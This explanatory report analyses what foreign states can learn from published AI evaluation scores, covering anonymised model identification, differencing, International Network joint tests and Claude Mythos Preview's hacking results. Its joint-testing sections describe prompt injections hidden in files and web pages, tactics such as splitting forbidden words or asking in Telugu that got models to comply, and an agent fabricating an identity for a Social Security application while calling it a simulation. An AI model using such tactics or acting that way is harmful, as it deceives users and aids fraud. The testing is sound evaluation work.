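Adding more benchmarks would help somewhat. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat GPT-5.4 mini by 3 to 7 points on CAISI's three mathematics contests. But benchmarks overlap so much that ten of them provide far fewer than ten independent clues. The unnamed model's scores may also come from a different harness or a compressed copy of the model. Gao and colleagues found that on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the 8-bit copies of gpt-oss-120B scored on average 9 points lower than the 16-bit copies. With differences of that size, a model's new scores can be closer to another model's published scores than to its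 own.

Matching cannot identify a model that is in no public table, because the nearest row always belongs to a different model. The analyst could reject matches beyond a maximum distance, but a new model may score close to an older one by coincidence. If the unnamed scores are higher than those in every public row, the model is probably new. Its strengths might then hint at the developer, since Burnham's work at Epoch AI found that part of a model's results depends on who made it. This would be weak evidence on its own.

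No published study appears to have tried to identify unnamed models from their benchmark scores alone, so nobody knows how often this would work.

Item-level results should make matching easier. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and found that models with similar totals can succeed on different items. Part of the difference comes from tendencies such as doing better on questions whose correct answer is "Yes". The study's purpose was to explain these differences, however, not to use them to identify models.

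### Subtracting one average from another

A tester might publish only the average of several models, so that no single model has a score of its own. This can fail as soon as the tester updates the average. Suppose four models average 61.0, and the tester later adds a fifth and reports an average of 64.2. The five scores must add up to 5 × 64.2 = 321, and the first four to 4 × 61.0 = 244. The fifth model therefore scored

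321 − 244 = 77.0

Statisticians call this differencing. If the tester rounded both averages to one decimal place, the answer is accurate to within 0.45 points.

The subtraction assumes that the first four models kept the same scores. If the tester reran all of them, and each run has a random error of 2 points, the estimate for the fifth model would have an error of about 6 points. This would protect the fifth model's score fairly well, although the tester probably reran the models for other reasons.

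A rival may need only one average. If it can buy access to four of the five models, it can test them and subtract their total from 321 to estimate the fifth score. With an error of 2 points on each, the estimate would be off by about 4 points. If the average for the leading American models in the Kimi K3 assessment covered just two models, either developer could use its own result to work out the other's.

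### Why a few developers are a weak disguise

k-anonymity is a standard for protecting personal records. A table meets it if every combination of identifying details in the table fits at least k people. Suppose a hospital publishes only each patient's age group and district. If at least 50 patients share every combination, then k is 50, and someone who knows a patient's age and address still can't tell which of 50 records is theirs.

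For an unnamed American frontier model, k is very small. Perhaps three or four companies could have built it, so a blind guess is right 25% to 33% of the time. Any further detail shortens the list. If the report says the model can process video, and only two of the companies have such a model, a guess is right half the time. The test date, the cost per task or an unusually high cyber score could also narrow the list. The developers can guess more accurately still, because each can recognise its own result and rule itself out if the result isn't its own.

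k-anonymity also has a well-known gap. If all 50 patients in a group have the same disease, an outsider learns what is wrong with a patient without finding the right record. A rival state is in much the same position. If every company that could have built the model is American, the rival learns what an American model can do, whichever company made it. Removing the name protects the developer's reputation and trade secrets much better than it protects a national secret.

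### Why differential privacy fails here

Differential privacy is the strictest formal remedy for differencing. The publisher adds random noise to a result, enough that nobody can tell from it whether any one member's data had been different. Let D and D′ be two sets of scores that differ in only one model. The published result satisfies differential privacy at level ε if, for every set S of possible results,

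P(result in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given D′)

At ε = 1, changing one model's score can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

The amount of noise depends on how far one member can move the result. With five models scored from 0 to 100, a single model can shift the average by 100/5 = 20 points. The standard method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a scale of

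20 / ε = 20 points at ε = 1

Half the time such noise is larger than 14 points, and 37% of the time it is larger than 20. A true average of 64.2 could easily appear as 45 or 80. The noise stops differencing, since an estimate of the fifth model's score would have a standard deviation of 200 points, but it also makes the published average useless to everyone else.

Weakening the guarantee doesn't help much. To reduce the noise to a scale of 1 point, the tester would need ε = 20. The guarantee's bound would then be e^20, or about 485 million, which is too loose to give meaningful protection. The tester could instead keep ε at 1 and average 100 models, but there aren't 100 frontier developers.

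A tester might also assume that every score lies between 60 and 90, in which case one model could move the average by only 6 points. But the tester would have to raise any lower score to 60 and lower any higher score to 90, and people would want to know about a score far above expectations.

Even if the noise were small, differential privacy would protect the wrong information, because it hides each member's contribution and deliberately preserves the group's overall level. When all the members come from one country, a rival wants to know that overall level.

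### What hides a score better

Coarser rounding works well against differencing because the subtraction multiplies the rounding errors, and larger pools multiply them further. The table shows the largest possible error in the score of a model that joins the pool, assuming the other scores stay the same.

| Averages rounded to the nearest | Pool grows from 4 to 5 | Pool grows from 19 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
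| 0.1 | 0.45 points | 1.95 points |
| 1 | 4.5 points | 19.5 points |
| 5 | 22.5 points | 97.5 points |

Typical errors are a little under half as large. Rounding to whole numbers therefore protects weakly in a pool of five but fairly strongly in a pool of twenty. A tester can avoid the problem altogether by fixing the pool in advance and never publishing averages for overlapping groups.

A larger pool also makes the average less informative. If one of twenty models improves by 20 points, the average rises by only 1, which hides the breakthrough from the public as well as from a rival. Including models from several countries would also make the average less informative about any one country, although a rival could test the models on sale and subtract their scores. With an error of 2 points on each of nineteen models, its estimate for the twentieth would be off by about 9 points.

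Publishing a score as a range doesn't hide much unless the range is wide. If a score has an ordinary error of 5 points, publishing only the 10-point band it falls in raises the effective error to about 5.8, and a 20-point band raises it to about 7.6. A rival that started with 10 points of uncertainty would still reduce that to about 6.1 using the 20-point band, compared with 4.5 using the exact score.

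Delay is the only one of these measures that makes the score itself less useful to a rival state. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, so a six-month-old score describes a model about 7 points behind the current best. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. By then the model may also be on sale, so that anyone can test it. But a rival that knows the trend can add the 7 points back, so delay mainly hides sudden changes in the pace of progress and surprising strengths in particular fields.

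## The joint testing exercises of the International Network

The International Network has run joint exercises in which government testers from several countries evaluated the same AI models. It published some results under the models' names and others with labels in place of names. The members wanted to compare their testing methods, and they stressed each time that the scores mattered less. A government outside the group can still read the scores and see how much official testers disagree.

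The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. China is not a member. The United States helped lead the first exercise and analyse the second, but is not listed as a participant in the third.

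| Exercise | Main models | How the results identify them | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | By name | Mathematics, reading, languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Both named, but results labelled A and B | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking |
| July 2025 | Six unnamed models | Models A to F | Fraud, leaks and hacking by AI agents |

### Three institutes test the same model

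In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and let it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. At first, the three scores still differed by more than 5 points.

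| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how each team's program picked the answer out of the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. A model that reasons step by step may write several lines before it gives an answer. If the token limit cuts it off, or the program picks the wrong number from the text, a correct solution counts as wrong.

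Singapore's corrected score was 6.3 points higher than its first one. The other two institutes reported margins of error of 0.5 and 0.6 points, which match the standard formula for chance error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. That formula doesn't account for faults in the tester's code, so readers couldn't tell from these margins that a mistake of this size was possible.

The mistake was as large as some of the differences governments report between models. A rise from 89.9% to 96.2% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.8. On CAISI's combined scale, that would be about 190 points, nearly the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. A foreign analyst who saw only Singapore's first score could have checked it by running the test on Llama 3.1 405B, but would have had to trust the score if outsiders could not use the model.

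On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes used different prompts on purpose, to see how much this would matter. The test asks questions about short passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that makes one up loses marks. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

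F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "late 1912" and the model writes "1912", P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67.

The British team gave basic instructions without examples and scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and scored 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving the prompt, and scored 82.7.

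None of these scores is wrong. The American score is probably closest to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a user would get by just asking the question. The scores differ by 4.2, 5.2 and 9.4 points between pairs of institutes. Predictions from public data are typically off by about as much (4.6 points), so an analyst who doesn't know the set-up may learn little more from an official score than from a good prediction. The analyst should usually treat the official score as a lower limit on the model's ability.

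Careful prompting can also inflate a score if testers tune the prompt on the same questions they use to calculate it. The Network's later guide for testers suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest. This removes the bias but makes the score less precise, because fewer questions count. If a model solves half the questions on a 100-question test, the standard error is 5 points when all of them count and 10 points when only 25 do.

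The American team also ran MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the Network published no scores for this test.

The joint test of Llama 3.1 405B showed non-members how much results from competent official testers can differ. They learned nothing about the model that they couldn't have measured themselves, because the model and all three tests are public. The members acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. Tests of AI agents involve many more settings, so their results may well differ more from tester to tester.

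### Two names and two labels

The February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. A short summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), names the two models tested as Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Gemma 2 27B, from Google, but gives no scores. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores and repeats the names, but calls the models A and B in the results so that readers can't tell which is which.

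The full set had 699 prompts, and the members translated all or part of it into nine languages. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property. Others were prompt injections, disguised instructions meant to make a model break its rules. Human reviewers decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone planning harm. On average they accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's.

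A third model also graded the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Often the answer began with a warning but then gave harmful details, and the grading model accepted it because of the warning.

An outsider could match the two names to the two labels with better than the 50% odds of a blind guess, because both models are open-weight and the prompts are on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Japan's team reported that Japanese prompt injections succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model and 33% of the time against the other. Anyone could run the same prompts on both models and see which is more vulnerable. The 31-point gap is probably large enough to show up even if the set-up differs somewhat.

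Japan's team used its own labels, Model 1 and Model 2. Its human reviewers checked 400 answers from each model and rejected 81 from Model 1 and 30 from Model 2. Since Model A did better overall, Model 2 is probably Model A.

Even with the names, it is not certain which models the institutes tested. Vij and colleagues describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2 27B, but the open-weight versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion. Either the description is wrong or the institutes tested a smaller Mistral model. Someone who reruns the prompts to identify Models A and B would have to consider both possibilities.

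### Agents that commit fraud or leak secrets

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third exercise, held in July 2025. The exercise covered AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a command line as well as write text. Singapore led one part, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and UK AISI led the other, which tested hacking skill.

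| Model | Description | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Larger, closed | Agent | Passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language |
| B | Smaller, open-weight | Agent | Passed 14% to 35% |
| C | Large, closed | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks |
| D | Smaller, open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 23% to 41% |
| E | Open-weight | Hacker | Solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench |
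| F | Open-weight | Hacker | Solved 56.5% of Intercode and 8.2% of Cybench |

Models A and B each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In the remaining tasks, the request was harmless but vague or risky, such as emailing a person who shares a name with someone else.

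An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, resisted a hidden instruction or handled a risky task safely. It failed a harmless task if it refused or couldn't make the tools work. On average, Model A passed about 46% of the tasks and Model B about 23%.

These pass rates reflect both good behaviour and technical skill, so a rival can't read them as capability scores. A high rate can also come from a lack of skill. The Canadian reviewers found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

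The rates are also imprecise. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and each result comes from a single run. Different national teams reported pass rates for Model A in English of 57.1%, 59.5% and 60%.

The choice of judge mattered more than any of this. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports average disagreement with human reviewers of about 23% for Model C and 28% for Model D. In most languages the judges were too lenient. On 25 harmless tasks in English, Japan's human reviewers passed one agent on 68% of the tasks and the other on 28%. A judge model passed the same agents on 68% and 72%, so an analyst who saw only the automated scores would have ranked them in the wrong order.

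### Two hackers and a mix-up

For the hacking tests, British, Australian and EU testers ran Models E and F on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a program or cipher. Intercode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 harder ones at the level of professional competitions. Each model had ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

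Neither model got much further when the testers doubled the token limit to 5 million. By contrast, McFadyen and colleagues found that the models in their study were still improving on short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. The July 2025 results are therefore weak evidence of how much a frontier model would gain from a higher token limit.

Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a failed download, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one Intercode task gave the filename as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues say the models could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways, but accept that these problems may have made the scores too low.

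The published accounts also contradict each other about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. In the results sections of the full report, higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance and make little difference to Model F's, but in the report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary, Model F is the one sensitive to temperature.

The results sections are more likely to be right, because they contain the data. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The sampling settings may explain the drop. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens (top_k), and only from those that together made up 95% of the probability (top_p), while Model E had neither limit. These limits exclude the least likely tokens, which a high temperature would otherwise make more common.

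Somebody probably swapped the labels when writing the key findings. An outsider could settle the question by running both models at several temperatures, but would first have to identify them, because they are labelled only "Model E" and "Model F".

### How well the labels hide the models

One part of the July 2025 report makes it easy to test whether agents can be matched by their scores. Japan's team warns that its labels for the agents may not correspond to those in the main report, while Australia's team used the main report's labels. Both teams graded the agents' answers in English. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent passed.

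| English tasks | Japan's A | Australia's A | Japan's B | Australia's B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 58 | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| Harmful request, leaks | 31 | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden instruction, fraud | 31 | 31 | 15 | 23 |
| Hidden instruction, leaks | 84 | 84 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless but risky request | 68 | 72 | 28 | 12 |

By the distance formula for rows of scores, Japan's A is about 5 points from Australia's A and 101 from Australia's B. Japan's B is 18 points from Australia's B and 96 from Australia's A. The labels almost certainly refer to the same models in both sections, despite the warning. But this match was about as easy as possible, because there were only two candidates and the two teams apparently graded the same answers. It doesn't show that an analyst could find the right one in a table of a hundred models.

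The descriptions of the models are more useful for identifying them. Of the nine languages in the exercise, Model B officially supports English, French and Hindi. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1 (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), and only the same three were in the exercise. This combination is unusual, since a developer that supports Hindi might be expected to support Mandarin or Japanese as well.

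Model B is therefore probably a Llama model. The clue doesn't show which one, because Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 would give the same three languages. Another developer's model might fit too.

The best clue to Model F's identity is its sampling settings, a top_p of 0.95 and a top_k of 64. Google recommends the same values for Gemma 3, an open-weight family it released in March 2025, four months before the exercise. Many developers recommend a top_p of 0.95, so the top_k of 64 is stronger evidence. The Network had also used a Gemma model in its previous exercise. Model F could well be a Gemma 3 model, but the testers may have chosen the settings themselves.

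An outsider could check both guesses by downloading the candidates and running the same public tests. Model F's behaviour would help identify it, because it explicitly gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts, often in emotional language such as "I am completely and utterly giving up". Model E rarely gave up and often used all its tokens instead. If Gemma 3 27B behaved like Model F and solved about 56% of Intercode, the identification would be fairly convincing.

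The other descriptions are vaguer. Models A and C are both large closed models whose developers claim that they can handle many languages but don't list them, which fits several companies. Model D is a small open-weight model that officially supports only English. For Model E, the testers set no top_k and a top_p of 1. These settings don't limit sampling and could fit almost any model.

Even a correct identification would reveal little about a country's best AI. The published accounts don't describe any of the models as unreleased, and four of the six are open-weight, so a rival could already test those as much as it liked. The labels mostly protect the developers from bad publicity, such as a report that a company's agent passed fewer than a quarter of the safety tasks.

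### What outsiders learn about the testers

A non-member government learns more about the institutes than about the models from these exercises. For the February 2025 exercise, France contributed an internal cybersecurity benchmark with 13,000 prompts, and UK AISI ran Mistral Large on it ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published neither the questions nor the scores. A non-member government still knows that France has a large private test of hacking knowledge, and can guess that France will use it on other models.

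The division of work shows what each institute specialises in. Singapore led the tests of safeguards in different languages, and UK AISI led both rounds of hacking tests. UK AISI also supplied the second round's statistical method, which separates the effects of the model, the benchmark and each setting. The testers used a version of Cybench that the American institute had published on GitHub. A non-member with its own testing body can copy much of this work, and would probably gain more from the methods than from the scores.

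The exercises also reveal weak points in the members' methods. Australia's team found that Model D disagreed with human graders on 45% of the fraud tasks and 65% of the leak tasks in Mandarin, compared with 16% and 34% in English. These figures exceed Model D's overall range, probably because the team counted cases that the graders couldn't classify. A Chinese reader could reasonably doubt any automated safety score the members publish for a model working in Mandarin.

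Some agents noticed that the tools were fake. In the English tests, this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. One agent made up an identity and submitted it in an application for a US Social Security number, while noting that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Testers elsewhere can use this finding to build more realistic tools. The Singaporean reviewers warned that an attacker could also exploit it by persuading an agent that a real crime is only a simulation.

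Other findings would help attackers more directly. In February 2025, both models resisted more than 90% of French prompt injections that hid forbidden words in fragments, but only 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer. In July, Models A and B refused to pose as a Kenyan phone company and send a customer a fake link when asked in English, but complied when asked in Telugu. Anyone with a translation program could try the same trick on newer models, so these details matter more for ordinary crime than for rivalry between states.

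### What the Network tells testers to report

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guide for outside testers, which covers many of the problems in these exercises. Under the guide, testers should report a margin of error with each result and state how much reasoning effort they allowed the model. They should also document whether the model's safeguards were on, which company hosted it and how they combined several attempts at the same task. If the model's output mentioned that it was being tested, they should report that too.

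Testers should check judge models against human graders on a sample of answers, and start with small trial runs to catch bugs. They should also compare early results with others' published scores and investigate any large difference. This last check might have caught Singapore's mistake on GSM8K before the three institutes compared results.

The guide doesn't discuss whether to name the model, but several of the details that make a score easier to interpret also make an unnamed model easier to recognise. For example, the guide asks testers to document temperature, top_p and top_k, and two of those settings are the best clue to Model F's identity. Seah and colleagues could have hidden the model better by leaving out those two settings, but readers would then have lost the most likely explanation of why a high temperature hurt one model and not the other.

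## Scores of unreleased models and dangerous capabilities

A rival state can test any model that is on sale, so an official score mainly saves it the effort of testing. If the developer withholds the model, the rival can't run its own tests, and a single published score may be its best evidence of how capable the other side's strongest AI is, including at hacking or helping to make weapons.

### Claude Mythos Preview

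Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access so they could look for flaws in their own products first. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions to the announcement, notes that many programmers in China use Anthropic's models even though they are officially unavailable there. Without a public release, those programmers could not use Mythos Preview.

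UK AISI had access to Mythos Preview and published its results about a week after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

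A reader can get a little more out of these figures. Ten attempts that average 22 steps make 220 steps in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged

(220 − 96) / 7 ≈ 17.7 steps

When Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually did. Most of its lead came from its three successful attempts.

AISI noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

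In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment and which no model had completed before.

| Model | Published | Finished the 32-step attack | 95% interval for the success rate | Finished Cooling Tower |
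|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | None reported |

### What ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. The first interval runs from 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would finish three or more of ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 65% would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result, so a foreign analyst who read "3 of 10" as a success rate of 30% would be claiming far more precision than the test supports.

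The same three successes are strong evidence that the attack is possible at all. If the true rate were only 1%, a model would succeed three or more times in ten about once in 9,000 such tests. For a state planning cyber operations, this may matter more than the exact rate, because a state can try again. At a success rate of 7%, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is

1 − 0.93³⁰ ≈ 89%

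This holds only in the simulation, though. On a real network, the first few failures might alert the defenders.

The increase from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement. If nine successes fell at random among twenty attempts, the two groups of ten would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower results make a real improvement more likely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also found that the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, while the newer one was much better at turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI says many people missed this difference at first, partly because both models scored near the maximum on the benchmarks then in use.

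UK AISI had the same problem with its shorter hacking tasks. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a fairly small token budget. The tests therefore showed that the model was strong but couldn't measure the upper limit of its ability. A rival reading these scores in May would have learned the minimum level of American hacking capability, and might have underrated the best model.

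A score for an unreleased model describes only the version that the tester received. This is a problem for any outside analyst of Claude Mythos Preview, because its two versions share one name and one announcement date, and AISI warns that a later version of a model can noticeably change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do.

### What the delay at METR withheld

METR tested the model before UK AISI did. It evaluated an early version in March 2026 and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR added the figure to its public tracker on 8 May. It publishes a figure once the model is public and it has an estimate it can defend. Part of the delay was the evaluation itself, which usually takes at least one or two weeks.

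The number itself would hardly have surprised anyone in March. Opus 4.6, which came out in early February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Extending that trend by six weeks gives

12 × 2^(42/89) ≈ 16.6 hours

An analyst with METR's public record could therefore have predicted the published lower limit almost exactly. That limit ruled out a sudden slowdown, but it could not show whether or how far the model was above the trend.

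For part of March, the delay may also have concealed that Anthropic had a stronger model than any on sale. In late March, before the announcement, Fortune reported on leaked Anthropic documents that described a new tier of models "larger than Opus", according to a Chinese commentary translated by ChinaTalk. After that, the delay withheld only METR's estimate of how strong the model was.

Anthropic had published many scores, and some outsiders used them to estimate the model's time horizon before METR reported it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That is above METR's interval, although METR tested an early version of the model and considers all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Readers could tell from Anthropic's scores that the model was very strong, but they could not agree on how strong, and METR's result did not settle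 the question.

A rival can't learn much from a missing score. In May 2026, METR's tracker had no figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, although all three models were public. METR says that it has limited capacity and sometimes skips a release, so a missing score doesn't mean that anyone is hiding a result.

UK AISI has also published some findings late. In February 2026, it estimated internally that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but the public figure stayed at eight months until May. The internal estimate implies growth of about 5.9-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for the public figure. A rival relying on the public figure would have underestimated the pace for those three months unless it also read METR, which had published an even faster rate for software tasks in January.

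### Statements that a model has reached a threshold

Developers sometimes reveal a dangerous capability without giving any score. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling such capabilities, sets levels for hacking skill, with Critical the next level above High. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level. The first customers got access two days later, but OpenAI limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

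Suppose a rival's best guess is that an unreleased model is at 60 on some scale, with an uncertainty of 10 points, and the threshold is 70. Suppose also that the developer judges the model's true level correctly, and says it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold whenever that level is above 62. The table treats each statement as the only one the rival hears.

| Statement | Chance of this beforehand | Best guess afterwards | Uncertainty afterwards |
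|---|---|---|---|
| "It has not reached the threshold" | 84% | 57 | 7.9 |
| "We cannot rule it out" | 42% | 69 | 5.7 |
| "It has reached the threshold" | 16% | 75 | 4.5 |

The expected answer, "no", barely changes the rival's estimate. The surprising answer, "yes", moves the best guess by 15 points and cuts the uncertainty by more than half. "We cannot rule it out" works like a second, slightly lower threshold, and raises the chance that the model is above 70 from 16% to 38%. On these invented numbers, a later confirmation like OpenAI's in September would move the best guess from 69 to 75 but reduce the uncertainty only from 5.7 to 4.5.

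A threshold statement can also be easier to interpret than a score, because the developer publishes the definition of the level in advance. A rival that reads "3 of 10 attempts" has to work out what success in a simulation means for real networks. If a framework defines a level by what a model could do to real targets, the developer has already made that judgement, and the statement reveals it.

The rival has to decide whether to believe a company's statement that a model has reached a level. A cautious company may say so before the evidence is clear, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High as a precaution. A company may also like the publicity that comes with a powerful product. The statement is still useful evidence, but because of these motives the rival should revise its estimate by less than the table suggests. The rival also cannot tell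 from a "yes" whether the model barely reached the level or went far beyond it.

A developer can reveal what a model is capable of even when reporting that it falls below a danger threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The first statement gives an upper limit on the model's ability and the second gives a lower limit. The second is more useful to a state, since few threat actors have more resources.

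Withholding a model can have the same effect as a threshold statement. By keeping Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic showed that it considered the model too dangerous to sell in the normal way. A Chinese technology commentator, translated by ChinaTalk, said that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is".

### UK AISI's results for unnamed models

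In its May 2024 update, UK AISI did not name five models it had tested, and instead called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The public could already use all five, so the colours mainly protected the developers from public comparison. UK AISI also sent each developer detailed findings for its own model.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems but does not name the models or their developers. It also withholds the details of high-risk tasks and the methods used to test them. AISI says the report is meant to illustrate trends, not to compare developers.

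The report gives aggregate figures in several sensitive fields. The best models completed 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023. Human experts scored about 44% on questions about solving problems in laboratory experiments, and the most advanced systems scored almost 90% higher than that, which implies a score of a little over 80%. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025.

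The report covers models released up to October 2025, so all of them had been released by the time it came out. But UK AISI tested some versions before their release, or with different safeguards from those on the public version, so a rival that bought access to the same models might not have been able to reproduce every result.

The charts also weaken the anonymity. They place results by the model's release date, and many include a line that rises whenever a model sets a new record. A reader can compare the date of each rise with a public list of releases. In early August 2025, for example, METR added GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.1 to its tracker on the same day, so a record from that week would have about three likely candidates. In a quieter week there might be only one. (For some models released before 2025, UK AISI tested a later version, so the date identifies the model but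 not the exact copy.)

A rival's engineers would probably learn more from the passages on testing methods than from the scores. The team spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model and raised the model's hacking score by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved software, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it needed with the ordinary version. The report describes the changes only in general terms, but the results give a rival reason to seek similar gains from models it already has.

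By April 2026, UK AISI was publishing results for Mythos Preview by name, even though almost nobody could use the model. It had earlier anonymised models that anyone could buy. In July, in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI went back to reporting only an average for the leading American models. Nothing in these publications suggests that UK AISI decided whether to name a model based on what a foreign state might learn.

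### How China reacted

Chinese commentators and industry analysts reacted to Mythos Preview within days. ChinaTalk found few Chinese observers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC worried mostly about access. Chinese security companies could not join Project Glasswing, so they would have to work without the model's help to find and fix the same flaws in software that China's banks, hospitals and government offices also use. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, predicted that weaker laboratories would find it harder to copy the best models, or even to learn how they work, once developers stopped selling them openly.

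In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, which he compared to a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. He based his argument on how quickly and cheaply the model found flaws, not on test scores. He also presented two tools of his own and claimed that one matched Mythos, but Reuters could not verify this claim (Quartz, 2026). Zhou put Chinese models 20% to 30% behind American ones. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him as saying that China "cannot wait" for its models to catch up before it starts looking for flaws. He sells security products, so he had a commercial reason to sound alarmed.

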